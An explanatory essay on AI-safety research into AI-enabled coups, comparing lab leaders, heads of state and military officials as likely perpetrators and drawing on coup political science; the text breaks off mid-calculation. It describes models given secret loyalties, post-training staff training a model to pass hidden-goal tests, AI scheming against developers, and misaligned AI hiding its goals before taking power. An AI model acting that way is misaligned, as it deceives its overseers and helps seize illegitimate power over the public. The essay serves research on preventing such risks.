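# Why AI safety analyses of AI-enabled coups rank heads of state and lab leaders as the likeliest perpetrators

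## What an AI-enabled coup is and who has studied it

An AI-enabled coup occurs when one person or a small group relies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to seize state power illegitimately. The subject is part of AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They named leaders of frontier AI projects (the organisations that build the most capable models), heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage one. AI safety researchers have more often worried about systems that escape human control, but the danger in an AI-enabled coup comes mostly from systems that do what the people controlling them want.

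### Three kinds of coup

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson sorts coups by who takes power. In a military coup, people within the armed forces do, most often senior officers, because they already have troops who follow their orders. The change is sudden and plainly illegal, and it can take surprisingly few people. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures from the political scientist Erica De Bruin that Hadshar cites in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

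To explain such numbers, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fire on comrades or end up on the losing side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A small force can therefore win if everyone else believes it has already won, even if most of the army preferred the old government. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by force or the threat of force between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies almost never have them, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

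In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power. This usually happens in steps, as loyalists are put into the courts and the legislature and changes in the law move authority to the executive. Davidson's case study is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the middle of the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The coup itself is hard to date. Hadshar describes the line between an executive coup and "backsliding", the gradual weakening of democratic checks, as blurry and political. Any estimate of how common executive coups are therefore depends on how much those checks must weaken before it counts as a coup. Davidson is nonetheless confident that mature democracies have held up well against military coups and less well against their own leaders, and in 2025 he gave Hungary as the best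 recent example of the latter.

Of the three forms, the corporate coup has the fewest historical precedents. In it, the leaders of a company seize power, and in this literature the company is one that develops AI. Davidson's precedent is the "banana republic", a poor country where a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup to suit its own interests. The comparison is loose, because the fruit company operated in a state much weaker than any that now hosts a leading AI company, and it still needed soldiers to seize power. Arms manufacturers may be a closer comparison, and Davidson knows of none that turned its weapons on its own government. He suggests two reasons: the weapons need soldiers to use them, and a modern army buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons designed by a single dominant company's AI would remove both obstacles. Davidson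 still calls this form the more speculative one because there is nothing in the past to check it against.

The three labels classify coups by whose power grows, but they overlap in practice. The banana republic coups were military coups carried out for a company, and a president who orders a robot army to clear the legislature would stage an executive coup by military means.

A frontier AI project, or "lab", is a company or government programme that builds the most capable AI models. A lab leader is a chief executive or other senior figure who controls a lab. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. A guardrail-free model, usually called "helpful-only" in the industry, lacks the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI developers. A misaligned AI pursues goals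 its developers did not intend, which is a different problem from an AI that obeys a developer with bad intentions.

### Where the analysis came from

Forethought, a research organisation that works on the strategic consequences of advanced AI, published the report on 15 April 2025. Davidson and Finnveden had done most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a good deal of AI safety work, but the report includes a note that its views are not the foundation's. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the authors had no cases to draw on. They reasoned from the political science of ordinary coups, a forecast of what AI will be able to do and some short invented scenarios, and identified three risk factors: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the strongest capabilities.

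In the same month, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It is a primer on internal deployment, defined as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, out of public view. Most of the primer concerns AI that schemes against its developers, but its second threat scenario is a company that accumulates power undetected until it can disrupt democratic institutions. The primer is best read as parallel work rather than a response to the Forethought report.

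In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short problem profile with three pathways: AI developers seize control, militaries stage coups, or political leaders use AI to entrench themselves. These are the corporate, military and executive forms under other names, and the profile is "largely based on" the Forethought report, according to a note in it. Hadshar rewrote the profile in late 2025 to cover extreme concentration of power in general, including a company that grows rich enough to bypass the state without a coup.

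Davidson meanwhile explained the argument at length in interviews, one with 80,000 Hours and another with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. In the second he ranked AI-enabled coups behind only a takeover by AI itself among the dangers of advanced AI, and ahead of it as a place to put extra effort, since so few people were working on the problem. The last notable addition of the year was a piece of fiction. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote and published in October 2025, follows an invented company chief who makes his firm's AI secretly loyal to himself. In a note to the story Kastner points out that the fear is older than any of this literature. Emails that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, include one in which Ilya Sutskever described the company's goal as "to make the future good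 and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.)

The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them present or elaborate one analysis. Hadshar wrote the newer profile and part of the original report. Kastner says that he drew heavily on the report, and thanks all three of its authors for comments. Davidson and his colleagues thank Girish Sastry, a co-author of the Apollo primer, as a reviewer. The field was also tiny. In the revised profile, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk, at a handful of organisations, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. However, the report's reviewers included De Bruin, a professional researcher of coups, so the political science did not come from AI researchers alone.

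### What the AI would have to be able to do

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, at equal computing cost, in the skills that matter for seizing power, above all weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence (breaking into computer systems). An AI that could outperform a general only by using a data centre for a week would not qualify.

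If that condition held and AI systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, they estimate that an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies at once. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a human employee, so together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The copies would also think faster, getting through a month's or even a year's worth of thought in a day. For physical labour, the authors cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd, who put the running cost of a humanoid robot at $18 an hour and thought mass production could bring it below $1. These figures all assume the premise and are not evidence for it. For that, the authors rely on the many researchers and industry leaders who thought it plausible within five or ten years, though they describe the necessary capabilities as "far beyond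 those we see today".

The argument depends less on other assumptions. The authors think a coup is more likely if a single lab is far ahead, but they see a serious risk even with several equal competitors. The argument applies to autocracies as well as democracies, and it doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem of misaligned AI. If developers can give AI the goals they want, someone can give it the goal of serving one person. If they can't, but the AI hides its real goals well, a would-be ruler may trust it, stage the coup, and later lose power to the AI. Only obvious misalignment would deter such a person.

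The original report's five or ten years already look cautious. The nonprofit METR tests AI systems on tasks that people have also done and tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a task they can complete, measured by the time it takes people. That length doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though they are getting harder to measure. METR also estimated in early November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI.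 In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, a lab will reach the point where it would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

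METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives reasons to discount some of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material allowed several plausible readings. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Still, the AI Futures Project is not alone in concluding that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra is a colleague of the METR investigators but did not work on their assessment.

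Other parts of the premise remain unmet, probably including strategic planning. In the AXRP interview, Davidson expected persuasion to arrive early, and cited from memory an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI posts did about as well as the very best human ones. He expected strategic skill to come later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas a political plan plays out in a complicated society and gives no quick score to train on. METR's newest results fit that expectation. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task closely resembles planning a coup, but the results suggest that judgement lags behind skills with a right answer.

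The most direct routes to a coup in the Forethought report depend on robots that can fully replace soldiers, and no army has them yet. When Hadshar revised the 80,000 Hours profile, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that any G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, though one such system would fall far short of an army. The automation of research inside the labs is well ahead of the automation of soldiers, so a lab leader could plausibly have a workforce of AI researchers some years before any president has robot soldiers.

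## What the ranking says and what it measures

In the second sentence of their Forethought report's summary, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that the people "most likely" to stage an AI-enabled coup are "leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state, and military officials". They repeat the list in the introduction, in the same order, as the source of "the biggest risks". They rank these three groups above everyone else but attach no meaning to the order within the list. A lab leader may command a workforce of AI researchers years before any president commands robot soldiers, but they never say which of the two is likelier to stage a coup.

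### The orderings inside the claim

The paper is more specific about perpetrators when it discusses the three risk factors. One of these is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately built into an AI system to serve one actor while it appears to serve others. The paper ranks an executive at a leading lab as the most likely to be behind one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could be too.

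The authors expect executives or senior government officials to be the ones who gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. They write that a head of state or a senior military official could stage a coup much more easily if AI systems had singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obeyed one person or small group ahead of the law or any institution. The table gives the authors' view of each actor.

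| Actor | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Easy to demand inside their own lab, mainly as a step towards secret loyalties | Likeliest | Likeliest, with senior officials |
| Heads of state | Likeliest, with military officials | Possible, as for any government official | Could demand it on national security grounds |
| Other senior government officials | Possible, if they automate the functions they run | Possible, more so if the state controls AI development | Likeliest, with lab leaders |
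| Military officials | Likeliest, with heads of state | Not named | Could demand it on national security grounds |
| Senior lab employees | Not named | Possible | May lose the access they have |
| Foreign adversaries | Not named | Possible, through insiders | Not named |

Readers can't add up the rows to find the likeliest perpetrator, because the report gives the three factors no weights and predicts that each will make the others worse. The rows also overlap if a government takes over AI development, since some officials then effectively become lab executives. In one of the report's invented scenarios, for example, the US government appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run a national AI project, and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots that are secretly loyal to him.

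In the paper's five complete fictional scenarios, heads of AI projects stage two coups, heads of state stage two, and a group of military officials stages one. No outsider stages any. The scenarios are illustrations and prove nothing about likelihood, but they closely match the claim that heads of state and lab leaders are the likeliest perpetrators.

### Means and opportunity without motive

The paper's argument is about who will have the means and the opportunity to seize power in this way. The means is AI capable and obedient enough for the job, and the opportunity is a position from which to get hold of that AI before anyone can object. The first footnote makes no claim about how many people would seek to do this, and the paper does not argue that chief executives and presidents are more ambitious or less scrupulous than civil servants and generals.

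A likelihood needs both parts. For any one person:

P(stages a coup) = P(becomes able to) × P(tries, once able to)

The report is almost entirely about the first term, the chance that someone becomes able to stage a coup. The second term, the chance that they would go through with it once able, can reverse the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab leader has a 20% chance of becoming able to stage a coup and a general has a 10% chance. If one in fifty lab leaders with that ability would use it, and one in ten generals, the lab leader's overall chance of attempting a coup is 0.4% and the general's is 1%.

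The ranking is more reliable at its extremes. Because the second term cannot exceed 1, the first sets a ceiling on the probability that someone stages a coup. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of ever being able to stage one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, however much they want to. A lab leader's ceiling is therefore far above an ordinary citizen's, whatever their characters, but we don't know how far below that ceiling the lab leader's actual probability is. The argument also considers people individually, and a very large number of people with low ceilings might together be a serious danger.

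There is some reason to think that motive follows opportunity. A footnote in the paper suggests that many people would consider seizing power only if they happened to find themselves able to. It describes a leader who consults a superintelligent model with no guardrails, learns from it that seizing power is the best way to get what he wants, and receives a plan that lets him plausibly deny serious wrongdoing. In the most plausible cases, according to the footnote, the person begins by seeking much less power. A president who wants officials to carry out his programme, or an executive who wants research to go faster, has an everyday reason to prefer AI that obeys him, even if he has no coup in mind. Besides vanity, the paper lists ideology and the belief that some catastrophe will follow if one does *not* take control as possible motives.

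People who have the opportunity to seize power don't always want to, though. The paper mentions George Washington and most of the presidents after him, who chose not to seek a third term. It also mentions the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority in the US Senate block legislation, which has survived although a simple majority could remove it. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that the heads of AI labs seem to have comfortable lives, and that a coup would be a poor bet for them if there were even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI they relied on had hidden goals. Davidson agreed that such a worry would make a company hesitate, but his baseline expectation was that companies will not be very worried and will deploy their systems widely anyway.

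Davidson did take motive into account when Filan asked him for a probability. His rough estimate of 10% for the United States rests partly on two judgements about company leaders. He thought they were quite likely to use AI to increase their own power at the margin, and gave the example of Elon Musk, who by Davidson's account was changing the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it would promote political views Musk liked. He thought it less likely that a key executive would do something "really egregious", such as order that an AI be given a secret loyalty. Both judgements are plausible, but he offered no data for either, and it is hard to see where such data would come from.

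"Best placed" would be a fairer wording than "most likely". Knowing who is best placed may be enough to design safeguards, since a rule or a security system can remove someone's means but not their ambition. The authors likewise think the threat is serious enough to act on despite their uncertainty about motive. But forecasting who will attempt a coup, or putting the three leading groups in order, would take more than knowing who is best placed.

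### Likelihood and stakes

The size of a risk depends on how much harm would follow as well as how likely it is, so the "biggest risks" are not always the likeliest. Davidson's comparison of countries shows the difference. In an August 2025 AXRP interview, he put countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, at "very large risk" of an executive coup. Their rulers have already taken at least half the steps, and could use their existing power to push loyal AI into the army and the government. He admitted that preventing this sometimes felt "a bit hopeless", but he called the United States "the most important case".

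The high likelihood in autocracies depends partly on what counts as a coup. Davidson accepted that in China the event might only cement the existing system. In an April 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, he and the host, Rob Wiblin, had discussed what checks on power remained there. Davidson pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party, in power since the late 1940s, still depends on soldiers, many of whom would refuse a truly terrible order, and on workers whom it must keep reasonably happy. Wiblin suspected that the party also had a fair amount of internal pluralism. Obedient AI would let one person do without all of these people. Wiblin noted that the top thousand or so officials would lose from this, which gives them a reason to resist it. Autocracies are the likeliest place for an executive coup if the term includes removing these last informal checks, but much of what Davidson fears in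 China falls outside the term if a coup must overthrow a constitutional order.

The record of past coups does not point to either country. Research that Forethought cites found coups most common in states that mix democracy with autocracy. Forethought claims that an AI-enabled coup could happen in an established democracy, not that one is likelier there than elsewhere. It does think that AI could push democracies towards this mixed form of government. Governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable because they do not need to tax their citizens, and the same might happen to a government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies.

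Davidson puts the United States first because it leads in AI. The danger could appear there earliest, and someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States and use its economy, army and AI to take the rest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supports this with an argument from Carl Shulman, a researcher who had raised the issue some years earlier. In this argument, the British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%, and Davidson says a comparable relative increase would give it a supermajority of world output.

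The arithmetic works if the growth applies to the ratio of one country's output to everyone else's, rather than to its share of world output, since eight times 25% is 200%. Britain's ratio went from 1:99 to 8:92, an increase of about 8.6 times. The same increase would take the United States from 1:3 to roughly 2.9:1, or 74% of world output. But Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution. The argument depends on AI compressing that growth into a period too short for rivals to catch up. Davidson also describes a more speculative route suggested by his colleague William MacAskill. Almost all of the sun's energy misses the Earth, so the first country to capture it could account for more than 99.99% of world production without taking anything from its neighbours.

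The United States could dominate the world economy without becoming a tyranny. Davidson thinks that if it kept many centres of power, it would probably share some of the gains, because influential groups there believe in trade and democracy and are friendly towards other countries. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep the price down. A dictator who took power in a coup could order all of them to charge extortionate prices, and the rest of the world would have no other source of AI as good. Filan added that anyone who stages a coup is probably already more bellicose than most people, and Davidson agreed.

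The stakes also depend on how long the regime would last. Dictators die and their subordinates desert them, but Forethought argues that AI systems could go on preserving and pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future. It qualifies this for a ruler who controls only one state, since outside powers could still intervene. A ruler who completely dominated the world would not face that threat. Permanence and global reach thus support each other, and both depend on the coup happening in a country leading in AI.

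How much weight this deserves depends on what one cares about, as Davidson acknowledged. From a humanitarian point of view, a coup in a weak country is a disaster for the people who live there, and it could become permanent if the new ruler struck a deal with a stronger power. From a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the very long-run future, a coup matters according to how much of that future the dictator would control, and the dictator of a weak country may control almost none of it. The emphasis on the United States follows mostly from the longtermist view, but also from what the authors think they can influence, since they wrote their recommendations for democracies. But they also name China as a possible future leader in AI, and if China did lead, the most likely place for an executive coup would also be the place where it mattered most.

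### The people who rank low

Terrorists hardly figure as possible coup-makers. Davidson discusses them as a rival danger, and in the AXRP interview he ranks AI-assisted biological attacks below coups, though he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He argues that few people want everyone dead, that those few have little money or equipment, and that everyone powerful has an interest in stopping them. Very many people want more power, he says, and many of them will control AI by default. Motive therefore helps put terrorists lower in this comparison, although the report makes no claim about motive for the people at the top. Precautions against terrorists can even help those people, because the obvious way to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists is to let very few people use it. The report strongly recommends against letting a single actor have such a capability.

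Ordinary lab staff rank below their bosses because executives can demand access that employees may not get, and because a lab that automates its research may replace the employees altogether. This ranking is a prediction about automated labs and fits present ones less well, since some staff are now very well placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Filan asked whether a lab's head of alignment, whose team works on making AI do what its developers intend, would be in a great position to do so. Davidson thought the people in charge of post-training, the later stage that gives a model its personality and goals, would be in a better one, since they might slip in an extra step and not report it. Ideally the conspiracy would include the staff who test for hidden goals, but it could manage without them if the post-training staff could read the testers' code and train the model to pass. Both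 men admitted that they did not know much about how labs work inside. Still, the report seems to reflect the same concern. It recommends giving powerful hacking tools to defenders first, but not to post-training staff or executives.

The report treats foreign adversaries as a more serious threat than their place in the ranking suggests. According to the report, major rival powers will probably have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and a few insiders could accomplish a lot with a state's hackers and researchers behind them. But Davidson expects armed forces to be looking for this kind of infiltration, because they already worry about Chinese attempts to take control of their systems. The early 80,000 Hours profile gives foreign governments a slightly larger role. It lists hostile ones alongside a country's own military leaders as actors who might make that country's military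 AI loyal to themselves, but it does not rank the actors in its three pathways.

The Forethought report lists hacking as one of the main routes to a coup, but it does not rank hackers among the likeliest perpetrators. This route requires far better cyber capabilities than everyone else has, and according to the report, only people with exclusive access to the best AI are likely to have them. In the report's illustrative scenario, the attacker is the president.

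One reader of the report objected that this overlooks outsiders. A lab can restrict ultimate control to a small and extremely trusted group, but many more people outside the lab may have the skill to break in. A hacker who impersonated one of the trusted few, or who secretly altered the model spec or the training code, might carry out the same coup as a disloyal executive and might hide the evidence from auditors. The reply was that this scenario is not implausible, and that it depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

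This objection shows how ranking individuals can understate the danger from a large group. Each hacker can do relatively little, but there may be thousands of hackers and there are only a handful of lab leaders. However, an intruder would be attacking an organisation that, on the report's assumptions, has the best AI in the world to defend it. The intruder would also have to hide the change from the lab's staff without an executive's authority to call off an investigation. The danger from outsiders looks greatest before any lab has a large lead, or when the outsider works for a state. The report recommends strong security against foreign hackers too, but it calls insiders, and senior executives above all, the most significant threat.

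The primer on internal deployment from the same month treats intruders as a separate category. It sorts possible coup-makers by their access to the AI rather than the office they hold: the AI system itself, people with privileged access, people with rogue access, or some combination of these. It does not list heads of state separately because it focuses on power that builds up inside a company, with an elected government as the likely victim. Its main example is an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers, who start with unrestricted use of the company's next model and may have no plan to seize power.

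## Why needing fewer human collaborators favours those already in charge

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers, tax officials and power station workers can refuse an order, delay it or report it to someone who will object. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through a society, even under a dictator, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that any ambitious project, whether launching a coup, invading a country or running Amazon, needs a great many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be.

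Presidents and lab leaders rank highest partly because they already run institutions, so they are the ones who can replace the staff with AI and decide whom the AI obeys. If AI reduced everyone's need for human collaborators equally, these leaders would gain no advantage over anyone else.

### What rulers need other people for

Dictators face few legal limits, so their dependence on other people is easier to see. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they have to keep down the majority who have no share in power and hold the loyalty of the generals, party officials and business elites who help them do it.

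Regime insiders bring down more dictators than the public does. Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

Even an uprising may succeed only because the army allows it. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd of about 100,000 people in Bucharest. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest.

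A ruler who can't do without an army also has to make concessions to it. Soldiers armed well enough to put down an uprising could overthrow the government, and Svolik describes armies that used this leverage to win larger budgets, control over their own affairs and influence on policy. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped to avoid this problem. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could put down an uprising without having to make such concessions.

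A few dictators, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, gain so much power that their allies can no longer rebel. Someone like Stalin starts as the first among equals and takes a little more power each time his allies hesitate to rebel. Svolik expects this to be rare, because each step risks a rebellion. The inner circle seldom overthrows an established autocrat. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. If AI did the work of the allies, a ruler might reach the same position without years of dangerous manoeuvring.

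New rulers also need the cooperation of people outside the government and the military. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that took power by force but faced such widespread discontent that it eventually handed over to a more democratic government. Its soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country couldn't function while so many people refused to work with the junta. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people who refused.

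### Why a small force can win

Svolik's figures show that insiders matter, but not how many of them a plotter needs. Singh, in *Seizing power*, studied that question using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He argues that a coup is a coordination problem, in which a general belief that the coup has won can make it win, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. The historian Danny Orbach's 2017 review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the side they thought would win, for their own sake and for their soldiers'.

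Filan doubted that a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it couldn't if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side, but said that even a tenth might succeed by storming the main buildings, frightening the senior commanders into silence and announcing on the radio that the generals support the new government. This could work because it is dangerous to be the first to object. In one tactic from Singh's book that needs no shooting, the plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone contradicts them.

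A stronger force can lose for the same reason. On Singh's account, the plotters in the Soviet coup of August 1991 had far more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt their own soldiers, cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and lost.

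Forethought credits the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty and their trust in one another's loyalty. Singh is more cautious about the cause. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says old democracies may be safe because people consider them legitimate, or because their institutions catch plots early. Wealth and a history without coups also help, and he doesn't think any one explanation stands out.

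Replacing human soldiers with AI would remove the protection against coups if that protection comes mainly from what soldiers expect of one another. A country with an automated army might keep some of it if it comes instead from effective institutions that uncover plots, provided that people still run those institutions.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. They defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive, and counted it as a success if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still update the data, and have added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

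A success rate of almost one in two makes coups look easier than they are. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never became a visible attempt, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Their data will therefore usually omit a conspiracy that collapses because a recruit reports it, so the success rate covers only coups in which enough people kept the secret for an attempt to take place.

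The count is also a poor guide to the people at the top of the AI ranking. Powell and Thyne removed 52 cases in which a leader seized extra power for himself, because they define a coup as an attack on the sitting executive. A company's leaders would count only if they worked through people inside the state. We can learn a good deal about generals from this record, but we can't use the 457 attempts or the 49.7% success rate to estimate how likely a president or a chief executive is to attempt a coup or to succeed.

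Singh's evidence has gaps too. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that his data start in 1950 and miss the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Orbach also thinks Singh gives civilians too small a part. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station and broadcast that they had won, in line with Singh's theory. But the coup failed after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned it. If civilians can do that much, a plotter who controls the army still has to worry about millions of them, and AI would have to replace or subdue more than just the soldiers.

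### From engineers to soldiers

Forethought expects labs to automate early because their executives have wide freedom in running their companies and automated research promises faster progress and more money. In one of its scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers convince the company that this would harm productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have leaked to a newspaper, including an order to give the next model a hidden loyalty.

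Governments might automate to improve services or cut costs, or because a leader wants more loyal staff. In the government scenario, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. The media protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. The resignations do him little harm if AI can do the work, and they remove people who might have resisted from inside.

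The military scenario begins with rising tension between two powers. Officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused.

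Forethought expects pressure for AI systems that respect the law, especially in the army and the government, where many people will be watching, so it doesn't expect AI to be singularly loyal by default. But it is hard to write down what a good soldier does, such as whether robots should obey the president or a court when the two disagree about what is legal. An AI system may know much less than a human officer about what is going on, and someone could give it false reports of recent events. Developers who don't trust it to judge the spirit of the law might train it to follow the letter, and then a leader could justify a coup with a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

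Ordinary workers lose their leverage in the same way. A general strike threatens a government because nobody else can do the strikers' jobs. Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take away from a person, even by locking them up. If AI can do all economically valuable work, a government can ignore a strike. Protesters would lose leverage too, because they rely on the army's reluctance to move them. Davidson imagines a president who uses loyal drones to clear the streets without shooting anyone, because he doesn't want to look more brutal than he has to. In this scenario, he gradually ignores more of the checks on his power as it becomes obvious that nobody can stop him.

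Forethought argues that a new ruler could replace even the closest allies who helped him take power with loyal AI. Something similar has happened without AI. Svolik notes that Iraq's Baath party got rid of its military accomplices immediately after taking power in 1968. Potential allies who foresee this have a reason to refuse at the start, while the plotter still needs them. But each must also guess what the others will do, and an ally who expects the coup to succeed anyway may prefer a temporary place on the winning side to none.

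### Why authority becomes more valuable

Anyone with enough money can pay for AI workers. Hadshar thinks this will make wealth itself more dangerous, because human labour is awkward to buy in bulk. People have particular skills, dislike some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. A rich outsider could therefore use AI instead of human helpers. But a coup must also get past the people who might resist it. An outsider can't replace them with AI, whereas a president can propose to automate the army and a lab leader can automate the research team.

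A president's control over an army currently depends on soldiers' willingness to obey. Davidson thinks American soldiers are very unlikely to help a president stage a coup, and recalls friction between Donald Trump and the military when Trump wanted its help to deter protests. If the army were made up of robots that obeyed the president without question, the president's formal authority would be enough to control it.

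A president might even be able to build a loyal robot army legally. Davidson believes that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but it doesn't provide for robot armies, and he isn't confident that a line-by-line reading would rule out a loyal one. Filan added that the Supreme Court tends to favour the text over the intention behind it. A president could also present the robots' obedience as normal, since no one has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. His opponents would then have to argue for a new restriction, perhaps in the middle of a crisis with China.

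People in office can control what the military buys as well as the orders it receives. Forethought suggests that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement to build a personal guard of military AI, which would require far less than a fully automated army. Unlike outsiders, people in office can also declare an emergency. Emergencies and wars give them a reason to deploy systems quickly and let them do so with less scrutiny.

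Singh found that, long before AI, coups were more likely to succeed the higher their leader's rank, because generals have the connections and influence to shape what everyone else believes. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and occupied large parts of it. According to Orbach, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Orbach uses the case to dispute Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter, but it also shows how much one recognised authority can do to settle what everyone expects.

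Leaders who already hold office also seem to keep illegitimate power for longer. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses data on self-coups from 1945 to 2024, found that leaders who came to power in a coup had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than those who extended their own power. Part of the difference may come from selection, since a leader probably has to be strong already to carry out a self-coup.

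A lab leader has authority only over a company, so loyal AI lets him do without his employees but gives him no control over soldiers or judges. He would still have to get the state to use his AI systems, which is why Forethought treats singular loyalty inside a lab mainly as a step towards secret loyalty.

### How many copies, and how many people

How large a workforce could AI supply? Forethought starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2030. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (simple sums on decimal numbers) per second. Companies don't keep their chips fully busy, so the calculation assumes 40% use:

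10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 8 × 10²² FLOP/s, or about 10²³

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If an AI system needed as much as a brain to do the same work, the company could run:

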